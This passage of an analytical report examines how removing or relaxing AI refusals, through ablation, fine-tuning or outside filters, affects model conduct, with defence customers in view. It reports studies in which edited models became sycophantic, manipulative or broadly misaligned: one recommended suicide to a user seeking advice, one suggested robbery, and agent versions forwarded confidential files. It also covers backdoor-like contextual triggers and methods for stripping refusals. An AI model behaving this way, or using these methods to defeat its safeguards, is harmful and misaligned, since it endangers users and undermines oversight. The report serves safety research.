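| Concessions such as "although" per 100 words of self-criticism | 0.79 → 2.18 | 1.29 → 2.28 |

The ablated models' extra optimism is the strongest result. Fafuła calculated uncertainty ranges by treating each week, rather than each decision, as an independent observation, and the ranges stayed well above zero for both families (8.5 to 16.0 points for Gemma and 5.0 to 9.7 for Qwen). The Warsaw market rose by about 15% over the period, but the original and ablated models saw the same market, and the ablated models were also more optimistic than the originals in weeks when it fell, by 9.0 points for Gemma and 10.3 for Qwen.

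The refusal direction may overlap with truthfulness. If it also overlaps with whatever makes a model cautious, removing refusals could affect tasks that involve no refusals. Fafuła leaves testing such mechanisms to future work.

The results on doubt are harder to interpret. When criticising their own decisions, both ablated models used fewer words such as "risk" and "uncertainty" and made more concessions, but stated confidence rose in one and fell in the other. All four models were about equally consistent in their bets when asked the same question five times, so a user who judges how settled a model's decision is by the doubt it expresses could be misled.

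One objection is that ablation merely makes a model speak more freely, revealing optimism it already had. Fafuła replies that freer speech should have raised confidence in both model families, whereas Gemma's fell. That reply relies heavily on a change of 0.008 on a scale of 0 to 1, which is too small to matter in practice. The share of Gemma's decisions with a confidence of 0.60 or lower also rose from 16% to 30%, which gives the reply some further support, but he chose that threshold after seeing the data.

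The ablated Qwen shifted even though it followed the task's instructions exactly as well as the original on his checks, so the shift was not simply a result of damage to the model. The ablated Gemma did slightly worse on one check, which required it to name a concrete event that would reverse its decision.

The study is one researcher's draft, and it has other limits. Fafuła registered three hypotheses before collecting the main data, and the planned analysis supported only the one about optimism. The second concerned decisions made with very low confidence, but all four models made almost none. For the third, about words of doubt, he had promised to fix the word list in advance but did so only afterwards, so he treats the result as exploratory. The task was in Polish, with one assigned role and edits from a single source. He accepts that the optimism could be a general shift towards positive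 or agreeable answers, and says tests outside finance are needed to tell.

Customers who download edited models could also run into the technical problems he met while collecting his data. An early pilot suggested that ablation made a model less doubtful and removed its low-confidence answers, but he traced this result to differences in how the original and edited files had been compressed. In the main study, the ablated Gemma came with an outdated formatting file that garbled the prompt, and he had to discard the run and repeat it. A ministry comparing a downloaded model with its original could mistake such a fault for an effect of removing refusals, or miss a real effect because of it.

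### Flattery, manipulation and moral judgement

*SteeringSafety* (Siu, Crispino and colleagues, 2025) looked for side effects across a much wider range of behaviour. It tested Gemma 2 2B, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B with five methods that change a model's activations while it runs, including ablation. The 18 sets of tests covered subjects such as hallucination (stating things that are unsupported or contradict the source), reasoning, moral judgement and the treatment of users.

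They summarise side effects in a measure they call entanglement:

E = √((1/n) Σ (y' − y)²)

Here n is the number of tests outside the target behaviour, y is the original model's score on a test and y' is the edited model's score. If only one of four scores changed, by 20 points, E would be √(400/4) = 10 points. Squaring the changes makes one large shift count for more than several small ones. It also removes the sign of each change, so a high E shows that the model changed but not whether it got worse.

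Removing refusals changed the models in nearly every area. The most consistent losses were in sycophancy (uncritical agreement with the user) and user retention (prolonging a conversation unnecessarily), which both got significantly worse on a test of manipulative design. The same test covers "sneaking", where a model asked to rephrase someone's opinion quietly changes it. This would be a serious fault in a tool that summarises sources.

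Reasoning, by contrast, hardly changed, with an entanglement below 2%, so a customer who checked only reasoning scores would have noticed very little. EdgeRunner's general tests showed the same pattern.

Siu and colleagues report that removing refusals lowered models' scores on simple ethical dilemmas by up to 26%. The loss was severe in Llama and negligible in Qwen, and explicit bias against social groups followed the same pattern. Removing refusals doesn't reliably make a model less moral or more bigoted, but a customer can't know in advance whether its model will be affected.

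Conversely, when the researchers edited Llama to hallucinate less, it refused harmful requests less often, agreed more often with toxic statements and did worse on the ethical dilemmas. A developer who edits a defence model to make it more faithful to its source documents could therefore accidentally weaken its refusals.

When the researchers applied the refusal edit only to requests like the ones it was meant for, the side effects shrank but did not disappear, and the edit kept most of its strength. Siu and colleagues hypothesise that models pack many concepts into a limited number of dimensions, so that editing one disturbs others. The tested models are small, and another language model, GPT-4o, scored their behaviour towards users. A check on two smaller Qwen models found the same sensitivity in social behaviour, but nobody has shown that it holds in the large models that defence departments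 buy.

Ablation may make some models more agreeable, which could explain several of these findings. A more agreeable model would flatter its users, challenge popular myths less often and be more optimistic about a company's prospects. This is a guess, since each study used different models and none tested all three behaviours together in a way that would confirm it. Qwen is hard to fit to this explanation, because its ablated version was more optimistic in Fafuła's study but its moral judgement barely changed in the study by Siu and colleagues.

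### Possible consequences for intelligence analysis

None of these researchers tested intelligence work, so what follows is inference. Analysts must judge whether a source is mistaken or lying, and say how sure they are. A model that rejects false claims less often could repeat an adversary's cover story in a summary, and a more sycophantic one could support whatever theory the analyst already favoured. If optimism about share prices carried over to other subjects, the model might underrate the chance that a ceasefire will collapse. If the model expressed less doubt, a weak assessment would read like a strong one, and analysts who had learned how far to trust the original model's confidence figures would have to relearn this for the new model. Each of these changes would probably be small, and an experienced analyst would catch some of the resulting errors, but a slightly overconfident assessment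 is harder to notice than a refusal.

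## Whether permission to comply changes a model's wider conduct

Some side effects of ablation, such as flattery and lower scores on ethical dilemmas, already involve a model's wider conduct. A larger worry is that a model taught to comply with harmful requests will start to lie unprompted or recommend harm to people who wanted ordinary advice. It might instead only become more obedient, so that it forges a letter when a user asks for one but doesn't suggest forgery to a user who asks how to pay off a debt.

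In *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, Schreiber and Goldstein (2026) warn that a defence ministry that fine-tunes a model to avoid excessive refusals could accidentally produce one that tries to deceive its users, sabotage systems and cause harm. They didn't train such a model. They based the warning on experiments in which researchers trained models on flawed code and bad advice, and it's not obvious that permission to comply has the same effect.

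### Emergent misalignment

Betley and colleagues reported the original result in 2025. They fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 requests for Python code, each paired with an answer that contained a security flaw. The users in the examples hadn't asked for flaws, and the answers didn't mention them. Afterwards the model praised Nazis, lied about factual questions and gave dangerous medical advice in conversations unrelated to code. The researchers called this emergent misalignment.

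The researchers measured misalignment with open-ended questions that contain no harmful request, such as "How do I make a quick buck?" The model gave misaligned answers 20% of the time on eight questions chosen for the interesting behaviour they produced. On 48 questions fixed in advance, the rate was 6%, which is the better guide to how often the problem occurs.

GPT-4o did not become broadly misaligned in two control experiments. One trained it on secure code, and the other on the same insecure code, but with the user in each example requesting it for a legitimate purpose, such as teaching a class. The answers in this "educational" set were identical to the harmful ones, so the difference had to come from what the requests implied about whoever answered them.

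In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) extended the experiment to wrong advice on subjects including health, law, personal finance and car maintenance. Every wrong-advice dataset made GPT-4o misaligned. After training on bad car advice, the model answered a request for quick ways to make money by suggesting a bank robbery, a Ponzi scheme and counterfeiting. Training on correct advice in the same subjects did not make it misaligned. That is encouraging for a ministry whose training examples are accurate answers, although the OpenAI datasets covered ordinary questions, not ones a model would normally refuse.

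The effect is less reliable than the early reports suggested. Schreiber and Goldstein reproduced it in GPT-4o, but it appeared in both training runs for only two of 12 open-weight models. Those two, DeepSeek-V3.1 and Qwen3-235B, were among the largest they tested, with more than 200 billion weights each. Emergent behaviour of this kind also depends on details that look irrelevant. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) found that a few good examples seemed to realign misaligned models almost at once, but that this was largely an artefact of response lengths in the training data. With the lengths evened out, the models could again be made misaligned and realigned repeatedly.

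### Obedience compared with malice

Betley and colleagues also compared the insecure-code model with a version of GPT-4o that they had fine-tuned to accept harmful requests. They called this version "jailbroken", though the word usually describes a model that a user has tricked into complying. The jailbroken model complied with harmful requests much more often than the insecure-code model, but the insecure-code model behaved worse on the open-ended questions, TruthfulQA and a test of deception.

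The jailbroken model complied most often with harmful requests but didn't give the worst answers to ordinary questions, so a willingness to help with harm and a tendency to propose it are at least partly separate. A customer therefore can't use one to measure the other. The comparison shows only that the jailbroken model behaved better than one trained on sabotaged code, which is a low standard. It doesn't establish that the jailbroken model's conduct matched the original GPT-4o's.

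*Sycophancy Towards Researchers Drives Performative Misalignment* (2026) also suggests that a model can be made more accommodating without becoming malicious. Models fine-tuned to flatter the user scored less than five percentage points higher than the originals on a wide range of misalignment measures. However, flattery is a mild form of compliance, and the training examples didn't include help with anything dangerous.

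Some researchers use the term "emergent misalignment" more loosely, which can make the evidence on compliance look worse than it is. *From Narrow Unlearning to Emergent Misalignment* (2025) removed refusals on one subject, either cybersecurity or safety, from two small models and found that refusals also fell on unrelated subjects such as bias. The paper calls this emergent misalignment, but it measured refusals, not whether the models became dishonest or started to volunteer harm. The result is further evidence that relaxation spreads between subjects.

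### What helpful-only models do unasked

A helpful-only model is the extreme case of permission to comply, so its behavior should show whether permission alone worsens a model's wider conduct. Wang and colleagues at OpenAI tested a helpful-only version of GPT-4o, which OpenAI had built by filtering refusals and safety-related questions out of the post-training data, then using reinforcement learning to reward the model for answering every request.

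The model scored 7% on the misalignment test before any further training. The test has 44 prompts chosen because they might provoke bad behaviour, and about a tenth of them come from users who seem vulnerable, so the score doesn't estimate how often the model would misbehave in everyday use. In about half of the misaligned answers, a user had asked an innocent question about a problem in their life, and the model recommended suicide and gave detailed instructions. Most of the rest were either reckless instructions for dangerous activities or lists of insults that nobody had requested.

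Those faults match what OpenAI had trained the model to do on request, which included offering cruel insults and giving instructions for self-harm. The model sometimes supplied such material when nobody had asked for it, and the researchers think this behaviour probably generalised from that training. It didn't show the broad malice of the insecure-code models, and it behaved normally on most of the questions.

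The model did more than obey requests, since it recommended suicide to someone who wanted advice. Yet its misconduct stayed close to the permissions it had received. If a scoped relaxation worked the same way, faults would probably appear first in the relaxed subjects, with the model volunteering material that the customer wanted only on request.

When Wang and colleagues fine-tuned the helpful-only model on harmless human-written datasets, such as programming problems, its misalignment score rose to as much as three times the starting level, and its bad answers were still mostly of the original kinds. They did not test whether this is specific to one model. After similar training, the ordinary GPT-4o gave misaligned answers only when its replies had also become incoherent, and its misalignment score was below 1% once the researchers excluded models that were too incoherent. A ministry that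 trained a helpful-only model on its own documents might therefore amplify faults that the same training would barely produce in a standard model.

After supervised fine-tuning on wrong advice, a helpful-only version of GPT-4o, which had no refusal training, became about as misaligned as the ordinary version. But when researchers used reinforcement learning to reward two versions of OpenAI's o3-mini for incorrect answers, the helpful-only version became substantially more misaligned than the other. They suggest that the starting model matters more in reinforcement learning because the model learns from its own replies. The helpful-only o3-mini still refused in some subjects.

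Developers have published little about how their helpful-only versions differ in conduct from the products they sell. The OpenAI score counts malicious intent and encouragement of illegal or unethical acts, but not flattery or honesty under pressure. There seems to be no public comparison of a large helpful-only model with its production version on both of these traits.

Conversely, a model that refuses nearly all harmful requests can still do something harmful on its own initiative. *It's Just a Small Weapon* (2026) trained several versions of OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b to follow a written set of rules. Each then answered at most 1.4% of harmful requests, and none showed severe emergent misalignment. But in a test where the model acts as an agent with access to a company's files, two of these versions each forwarded confidential documents to an outside address in a case where the original model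 had declined to. These are single examples, and the paper doesn't present them as typical.

### The character that the examples suggest

The leading explanation for emergent misalignment is that training changes which character a model plays. In pretraining, a model learns to imitate the many kinds of people who appear in its training text. Post-training then makes the helpful assistant its usual character. If fine-tuning rewards behaviour that the assistant would not normally show, such as slipping flaws into a customer's code, the easiest adjustment may be to strengthen a character who would. The change then also affects the model's answers on other subjects, such as politics and medicine, because that character has views on them too.

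Wang and colleagues found evidence for this inside GPT-4o. They used a sparse autoencoder, the tool that Joad and colleagues used on Gemma, to search about 2.1 million features for those whose activity increased most after training on bad advice. They then tested the effect of strengthening or weakening each one. The most influential feature, which they named the "toxic persona", responds in ordinary text to the speech of morally dubious characters. Strengthening it made the original GPT-4o misaligned, and weakening it made the misaligned models behave better. The o3-mini models they had rewarded for wrong answers sometimes wrote in their reasoning that they were playing a "bad boy" or another character.

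One finding suggests that permission to comply could strengthen the same character. The toxic persona feature also responds strongly to jailbreak prompts, especially those that tell a model to play someone without rules. In the text that models learn from, characters who will help with anything are often unpleasant in other ways too. But Betley and colleagues' jailbroken model didn't behave like their model trained on insecure code, so training a model to accept harmful requests doesn't give it the whole toxic character.

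The forum post *Emergent Misalignment as Contextual Role Inference* argues that misalignment seems to spread beyond the training domain because the model infers what role it is meant to play, not because training causes general damage to its weights. The best support for this is that changing the stated purpose of the training examples can stop the spread even if the answers stay the same.

On this view, the important question for a defence customer is whether "I answer lawful military requests" and "I answer anything" are distinguishable from the examples. A small calculation shows why they might not be. Suppose training favours one character over another in proportion to how well each predicts the examples:

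odds after training = odds before training × P(examples | A) / P(examples | B)

Suppose professional A answers 99% of lawful military questions and refuses 95% of requests to help harass someone, while professional B answers every military question and refuses only 5% of the harassment requests. One answered military question is weak evidence for B over A, with a likelihood ratio of 1/0.99. A thousand such answers favour B by 1/0.99¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 23,000 to 1. Each refusal of a harassment request favours A by 0.95/0.05, or 19 to 1, so four refusals would outweigh the thousand answers.

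The numbers are invented, and training doesn't literally perform this calculation. But the calculation shows how a dataset with only answers and no refusals can favour the more permissive character, even when every answer is proper. It also shows why adding a few well-chosen refusals might help a lot, which is the argument for the mixed training that FitzGerald and colleagues propose.

Training examples can carry other hints about who is answering. A question phrased in military staff language, with an answer that mentions the rules of engagement, fits a professional much better than someone who will say anything. Accurate answers also suggest a professional, because a malicious adviser would probably give some bad ones. I expect these hints to matter, but nobody seems to have trained two models on the same military answers, one with signs of a lawful setting and one without, and compared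 their conduct in other domains.

Fine-tuning on lawful data can still change a model's behavior in other domains. In the forum post *Selective Generalization*, one of the researchers recalls fine-tuning a model on risky but apparently harmless economic decisions, after which it preferred conspiracy-minded alternative media. The shift was milder than in models fine-tuned on insecure code, but it went well beyond economics. The ablated models' optimism in Fafuła's share-betting task might also reflect a change of character, though he didn't test that.

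### Why a narrow change is harder to learn

A customer wants training to change the model's behaviour in one domain only, but there is evidence that it tends to change behaviour more generally. In 2025, Turner, Soligo and colleagues trained models to give bad medical advice. They could limit the bad advice to medicine, but they had to add a penalty for changing the model's behaviour on other subjects. Without the penalty, training led to general misalignment, which fitted the examples more efficiently and was more stable.

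Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, varied the training schedule to see whether a model could learn a narrow task with less harm to its behaviour on other questions. None of their strong runs learned the task as well as the standard run while behaving better on other questions.

Schreiber and Goldstein are more hopeful about stopping training early. They saved copies of each model during training and found that it usually learned to write insecure code before it became misaligned. In five of the seven training runs that produced misalignment, stopping early avoided it while keeping at least 90% of what the model had learned about the task. In the other two, it kept 75% and 87%. This is compatible with Zhang and colleagues' result, because they were looking for runs that gave up no performance on the task, and stopping early gives up some. Losing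 a little of the new skill to avoid misalignment could be worthwhile for a customer.

How far bad conduct spreads may depend as much on the task as on the subject. *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods* (2026) describes models trained on bad responses for one task in one subject. Their misconduct spread readily to other subjects when the task stayed the same, but much less to other tasks, even in similar subjects. It did transfer strongly between advice and tutoring. If compliance spreads in the same way, a model allowed to give advice on explosives could give worse advice on medicine or money, while one allowed only to translate documents about explosives might be safer.

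### Explaining the behaviour during training

Researchers have tried to use the role explanation to prevent misalignment. In inoculation prompting, the trainer adds an instruction to each training example that asks for the unwanted behaviour or gives an innocent reason for it, then leaves the instruction out when the model is in use. The instruction accounts for the behaviour, so the examples no longer suggest that the model has a bad character. According to Schreiber and Goldstein, this cut emergent misalignment in GPT-4.1-mini from about 20% to about 3%.

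*Inoculation Prompting* (2025) suggests that Betley and colleagues' educational examples worked for the same reason. Models trained on them still wrote insecure code about as often as those trained on the original set, so the stated purpose had prevented wider misconduct without stopping the models from learning the task. A ministry could similarly state in each training example that the user is an authorised member of the armed forces with a lawful task.

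*Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (2026) applies the preventive step earlier in training. After fine-tuning on risky advice, one of its models gave misaligned answers at a rate of 0.21 on the subject it was trained on and 0.17 on other subjects. The rates for comparable models without the step were 0.49 and 0.41. Ordinary inoculation prompting reduced misaligned answers more on the trained subject and about as much on others. Neither method eliminated them.

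### Misconduct that depends on context

Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) raise the most important objection to these remedies in *Conditional misalignment*. They asked models that appeared to be cured the usual questions, then asked again in a form that resembled the training data. Some of the models then misbehaved. The table gives the share of misaligned answers in four of their experiments. The first row gives the range over three selected questions, and the other rows give averages over the eight standard questions.

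| Training | Model | Ordinary prompts | Prompts resembling the training data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recipes, 20% of them fish dishes with a poisonous ingredient | GPT-4o | 0% | 1.4% to 8.7% |
| Chat data mixed with 20% insecure code | GPT-4o | below 0.4% | 22.3% |
| Insecure code, then 10,000 harmless chats | GPT-4o | near zero | 0.41% |
| Insecure code requested for education | GPT-4.1 | near zero | 7.1% |

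The cues that triggered bad behavior were often harmless in themselves. The model trained on recipes sometimes behaved badly when a user was bored on a fishing trip, but behaved well when the user was bored on a road trip. It also matched the original GPT-4o on TruthfulQA, so a customer running a general test of truthfulness would have found nothing wrong.

The result for educational examples is closest to the defence case, because those examples had a legitimate reason for their content. Betley and colleagues had found that stating the reason prevented misalignment. Dubiński and colleagues found that GPT-4.1 trained on such examples became misaligned when the question mentioned preparing materials for a class, while a control model trained on secure code did not. The effect was much weaker in GPT-4o, at 0.3% with the same cue, so it may depend heavily on the model.

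Inoculation prompting had the same weakness. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 on insecure code with an instruction that called the model malicious and evil. Without an instruction, the model mostly behaved well, but it gave misaligned answers when told to be truthful or honest, even though this means nothing like the training instruction. This is probably because any instruction about the assistant's character looked enough like the one used in training. *Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting* (2026) supports this explanation. Prompts that brought back more of the suppressed behaviour produced activations closer to those of the training instruction, and this similarity predicted the effect better than similar wording did.

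GPT-4.1 gave fewer misaligned answers when it was trained on answers it had written itself. In an experiment with deliberately false answers to trivia questions, it gave misaligned answers 11.6% of the time when prompted with the original training instruction, compared with 21.6% after training on another model's answers. Training on self-written answers also reduced misaligned answers in DeepSeek-V3.1, but not in Qwen3-32B.

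A public chatbot that misbehaves only when a user mentions fishing will rarely misbehave. If a defence model's misconduct depended on a military context, it could appear often, because the model's standing instructions would probably say in every conversation that it serves the armed forces, and its users would ask the kind of question it saw in training. If relaxing its refusals had also taught it something bad, ordinary use would bring that out, while general safety tests would show no problem. However, Dubiński and colleagues' models had all learned from data with something wrong in it, such as hidden flaws or poisoned food, and training on accurate answers to lawful questions may not have the same effect.

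## Whether a relaxation for weapons or intelligence work can be confined

A customer that wants only some refusals removed needs two measurements. One is the gain, meaning the fall in refusals in the target domain. The other is the loss, meaning the fall in refusals in every other domain:

G = r − r′ (target domain)

Lᵢ = rᵢ − rᵢ′ (each other domain i)

Here r is the share of test requests that the model refused before the change, and r′ is the share it refused afterwards. There is one gain but many losses, and averaging the losses can hide the one that matters. Suppose a model keeps all its refusals about fraud, bombs and copyright, but its refusal rate on stalking falls by 60 percentage points. Its average loss over the four domains is 15 points, yet few employers would want to give it to their staff. A loss of five points on chemical weapons could also do more harm than a loss of 20 on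 copyright.

Two of the ablations described earlier do poorly on this measure. The Swiss court's gain of 6.8 points came with a loss of 41, and FitzGerald and colleagues' gain of 66.5 points came with a loss of about 38. Neither team was trying to confine the change to one subject, though.

### A hacking edit to Kimi K2

Hadetskyi and colleagues at Cracken AI tried to confine a relaxation of refusals to one domain. They edited Kimi K2, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, and then counted its refusals on two sets of requests, one they had put together themselves and one compiled from public safety benchmarks.

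| Test set | Subject | Refused before (%) | Refused after (%) | Fall in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cracken AI's own | Cybersecurity (target) | 100 | 7 | 93 |
| Cracken AI's own | Privacy violation | 100 | 44 | 56 |
| Cracken AI's own | Illegal goods | 100 | 56 | 44 |
| Cracken AI's own | Violence | 100 | 75 | 25 |
| Cracken AI's own | Misinformation | 100 | 88 | 12 |
| Cracken AI's own | Explicit content | 100 | 100 | 0 |
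| Public benchmarks | Cybercrime (target) | 88 | 51 | 37 |
| Public benchmarks | Misinformation | 98 | 74 | 24 |
| Public benchmarks | Harassment | 88 | 74 | 14 |
| Public benchmarks | Chemical and biological | 100 | 88 | 12 |
| Public benchmarks | Copyright | 50 | 40 | 10 |
| Public benchmarks | Illegal activities | 91 | 85 | 6 |

On the company's own test, refusals fell by 93 points in the target domain, by an average of 27 points in other subjects, and by 56 points in the worst-affected of those. On the public benchmarks, the falls were 37, 13 and 24 points. In both cases, refusals fell about three times as far in the target domain as in the average other subject, but only about one and a half times as far as in the worst-affected one. The reported selectivity ratio of 13 to 1 is much more flattering, but it seems to come from dividing the 93-point fall by the 7% of refusals that remained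 in the target domain, which doesn't measure the loss of refusals outside it.

The difference between the two tests matters as much as the losses. On the public benchmarks, the edited model still refused half of the cybercrime requests. Hadetskyi and colleagues noticed that it answered requests similar to the examples used to make the edit and complied less as requests became less similar, which they describe as a kind of overfitting. The examples focused on offensive exercises, and the researchers warn that the edit may work differently for threat intelligence, forensics or defensive security. A ministry that relaxed refusals for weapons work could likewise get a model that answers questions like the collected examples but refuses others that come up in the field.

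The individual percentages are also rough. The company's test has at most 32 requests in each subject outside cybersecurity, so a measured refusal rate of 44% has a standard error of about nine points (√(0.44 × 0.56/32) ≈ 0.09), and more if some of the 32 were harmless. The test has at most 16 requests for explicit content, and a model that refuses all of them could still have a true compliance rate as high as 17%, since a model with that rate would refuse all 16 about one time in 20. The researchers detected refusals by searching for stock phrases, so a vague reply that contains none of them counts as compliance, which may exaggerate both the gain and the losses.

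Tests with MMLU, a general knowledge benchmark, showed almost no damage to the abilities of the 24 edited models. None lost more than 0.028 on a scale of 0 to 1. But MMLU scores also barely changed in the ablated models whose TruthfulQA scores fell, so they can't rule out the losses of truthfulness that other teams found.

### The same edit on other models

Kimi K2 was unusual. Hadetskyi and colleagues applied the same kind of edit, aimed at hacking, to 24 open models ranging from 0.6 billion to about a trillion weights. The table shows the average and median fall in refusals on the public benchmarks.

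| Subject | Average fall (points) | Median fall (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Misinformation | 22.3 | 17.0 |
| Cybercrime (target) | 15.5 | 11.5 |
| Harassment | 14.0 | 10.0 |
| Chemical and biological | 13.3 | 8.0 |
| Illegal activities | 12.3 | 6.5 |
| Copyright | 8.2 | 5.0 |

On average, an edit aimed at hacking removed more refusals about misinformation than about hacking, and almost as many about harassment and chemical weapons. The researchers suspect that refusals on some subjects are easier to remove. Kimi K2 was the only model whose refusals fell clearly more in the target domain than in every other subject. In Google's Gemma 3 12B, the effect was also somewhat specific to the target domain.

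The researchers class 12 of the models as highly susceptible, seven as partly susceptible and five as resistant. Some susceptible models, such as Microsoft's Phi-4-mini, lost refusals across every subject. Mistral Large, with 123 billion weights, lost none. A customer that wants refusals relaxed in only one domain gains nothing from using this method on a resistant model.

Size doesn't predict which group a model falls into. Alibaba's Qwen3 8B lost 38.9 points overall, while the larger Qwen3 14B lost 1.4. Hadetskyi and colleagues think the best predictor is how the developer trained the model to refuse. They report that models trained with the method Alibaba used for Qwen3 lose only 5 to 8 points, but Qwen3 8B lost far more, so the predictor is weak evidence for choosing a model. A ministry would have to edit the model it was considering and measure the loss.

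The team used one fixed recipe for every model, and adjusting it for each model could probably give better results. Two other results suggest that the problem is not only one of tuning. Petrov (2026), in *On the Failure of Topic-Matched Contrast Baselines in Multi-Directional Refusal Abliteration*, tried to remove the subject matter from the refusal directions of an Alibaba model with two billion weights, so that only refusal remained. The model refused all ten test requests before the edit and at least nine of them after every version of it. With one small model and ten requests, the test shows little more than that an obvious refinement can fail.

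The other result led Joad and colleagues to conclude that refusal directions track the reason for refusing more than the topic. They rewrote harmful requests to keep the subject but give the model a different reason to decline. When they built new directions from the rewritten requests, the model's refusals mostly followed the new reason. If they are right, a customer may not be able to remove only the refusals about weapons, because the model may not represent them separately from other refusals. It may decline to explain an ambush and decline to help a stalker for the same reason, that somebody could get hurt.

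Findings in this work depend heavily on the choice of test. In *Is Abliteration Getting Harder?*, Young (2026) compared older and newer models and found that changing the source of the test prompts could reverse which group appeared to keep more of its refusals.

### Protecting refusals during fine-tuning

Customers who prefer fine-tuning to editing can try to hold refusals in place while the model learns something else. Asif and Amiri built a training method, RefusalGuard, that does this with a penalty. They measure the refusal directions of the original model, then train it on the new task while charging it for any change along those directions:

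total loss = task loss + λ‖P(x′ − x)‖²

Here x and x′ are the model's activations at the same point in the text, before and after the learned change. P keeps only the part of the change along the refusal directions, and λ sets the strength of the penalty on that part. In two dimensions, with a refusal direction of (1, 0), a change of (0.3, 2) adds 0.09λ to the loss, while a change of (2, 0.3) adds 4λ. Training therefore pushes the model to learn the task by changing the second dimension rather than the first.

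They tested this under harsh conditions, by fine-tuning on ten harmful examples. The table gives the range of attack success rates over three sets of harmful requests, along with accuracy on school mathematics. Circuit breakers and RepBend are earlier protective methods that also act on a model's internal representations.

| Training method | Attack success, Llama 3.1 8B (%) | Attack success, Gemma 2 9B (%) | Mathematics, Llama (%) | Mathematics, Gemma (%) |
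|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 69.0–75.0 | 67.5–74.0 | 76.0 | 70.5 |
| Circuit breakers | 21.5–27.0 | 24.5–30.0 | 73.0 | 67.5 |
| RepBend | 10.5–14.5 | 13.0–17.5 | 70.5 | 65.0 |
| RefusalGuard | 0.9–2.0 | 1.3–3.0 | 67.0 | 60.4 |

The protection is strong, but each method that preserved more refusals also did worse at mathematics. RefusalGuard scored nine or ten points lower than ordinary fine-tuning in mathematics, and six to seven points lower on two other tests of ability. A drop from 76.0% to 67.0% is a relative fall of 12%, within the range that FitzGerald and colleagues called unacceptable. The exact attack success rates warrant the same caution as Asif and Amiri's other figures, because their measures of refusal and harm are inconsistent with each other here too.

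RefusalGuard also protects every refusal, including those a defence customer wants to remove. It preserved refusals when the model was trained on ten examples of harmful compliance, and it would presumably do the same with a thousand examples of answered artillery questions, since the model may refuse those through the same directions. A customer could apply the penalty only to requests outside the target domain. Turner, Soligo and colleagues used a penalty of that kind to confine bad medical advice, but Asif and Amiri didn't test one for refusals, so their work doesn't show how much of the gain would remain.

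### Repairing refusals afterwards

A developer can also repair a model's safety after fine-tuning has damaged it. Chhabra, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Restoring General and Improving Domain-Specific Safety in Fine-Tuned LLMs Without Retraining*, took five publicly available models that other people had fine-tuned for medicine, law or finance. They added the original model's refusal direction back into the weights in a way that acts mainly on harmful requests. The repair needs no further training and no examples from the specialist field.

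The table shows how often each model complied with harmful requests in its own field, how often an automated attack got harmful answers, and how much the repair changed wrongful refusals of everyday instructions.

| Model | Harmful requests in its field, before → after (%) | Automated attack, before → after (%) | Change in wrongful refusals (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B, medicine | 28.8 → 11.6 | 31 → 6 | +0.2 |
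| Llama 2 7B, law | 17.0 → 6.5 | 66 → 43 | −0.8 |
| Llama 2 7B, finance | 8.5 → 7.1 | 62 → 47 | +0.1 |
| Gemma 2 9B, medicine | 20.0 → 5.4 | 36 → 0 | +0.3 |
| Gemma 2 9B, finance | 71.8 → 7.0 | 66 → 1 | +1.3 |

These are good results for a repair that needs no retraining, and the models kept nearly all of their specialist knowledge. The largest loss of general ability was five points on a reading test, in the Gemma finance model, which also had the most to repair. However, a different kind of attack succeeded slightly more often against that model after the repair, 10% of the time instead of 8%. Four of the five models had complied with at most 1% of plainly worded harmful requests before the repair, so there was often little to fix on such requests.

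The first column of results is a problem for relaxing refusals in only one domain. Chhabra and colleagues count it as a success that the repair raised refusals in medicine, law and finance without any data from those fields. If a ministry relaxed a model's refusals on artillery questions and then repaired the model this way, the repair would probably bring back some of those refusals. This is an inference, because the researchers didn't try the repair on a deliberately relaxed model.

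The small changes in wrongful refusals don't settle the question either, because the researchers measured them with 1,000 everyday instructions, which hardly any model refuses. The veterans' questions are legitimate but sound dangerous, so a repair that strengthens the model's reaction to danger could affect them much more than it affects a request for a recipe.

FitzGerald and colleagues propose post-training from scratch, which would in principle avoid the need to protect or restore existing refusals. No one has published measurements of its benefits or harms. A fair test would post-train the same pretrained model twice, once with the military refusal examples and once without, then count each version's refusals in every domain. The test would be expensive, and the companies best placed to run it have the least reason to publish the result.

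### Leaving the weights alone

The remaining option is to change the safeguards around the model, and Anthropic now sells access on this basis. In June 2026 it released Claude Fable 5 for general use and, in collaboration with the US government, Claude Mythos 5 for a small group of cyberdefenders and infrastructure providers. Anthropic described them as the same underlying model, with safeguards lifted in some areas for the second group. According to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026), Fable 5 passes certain requests about hacking, biology and chemistry to Claude Opus 4.8, a weaker model that lacks the reasoning ability to complete the most dangerous ones.

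Their successors, Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, followed on 1 September. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) describes them as two configurations with identical weights. Fable 5.1 has additional safeguards that block high-risk tasks in domains such as biology and cybersecurity. Anthropic relaxes some of these in Mythos 5.1 for individuals and organisations it has vetted. It runs a verification programme for the life sciences and planned to relax the cybersecurity safeguards through a separate one. eWeek's *Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1* (2026) reports that access to Mythos 5.1 was limited at launch to certain US organisations.

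Removing safeguards without changing the model's weights can relax one domain and leave another as it was. AiNews reported in June that Anthropic planned to give selected biology researchers a version of Fable 5 without the biology and chemistry safeguards but with the cybersecurity safeguards still in place. Because the weights don't change, the loss from changes to the model is zero. None of the edits Hadetskyi and colleagues made to a model came close to zero loss.

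This approach, though, only helps with refusals that the outside safeguards cause. The system card reports that Mythos 5.1 still refused malicious coding requests about as often as other recent Claude models while helping with legitimate security work. To let a soldier get an answer about an ambush, the developer would first have to train the model to answer such questions and then block them from outside for everyone else. That would move the boundary out of the weights, but it would rely more on the filter and bring back the risks of training a model to comply.

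Filters also make mistakes. Anthropic chose a wide safety margin for Fable 5.1 because of the model's hacking ability, and it says the filters will still block some harmless and borderline uses. They trigger wrongly less often than Fable 5's did at launch, but more often than those of Claude Opus 5, another Anthropic model. If a filter fails, it can also expose a model capable of real harm. Anthropic judges that Mythos 5.1 could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known chemical or biological weapon.

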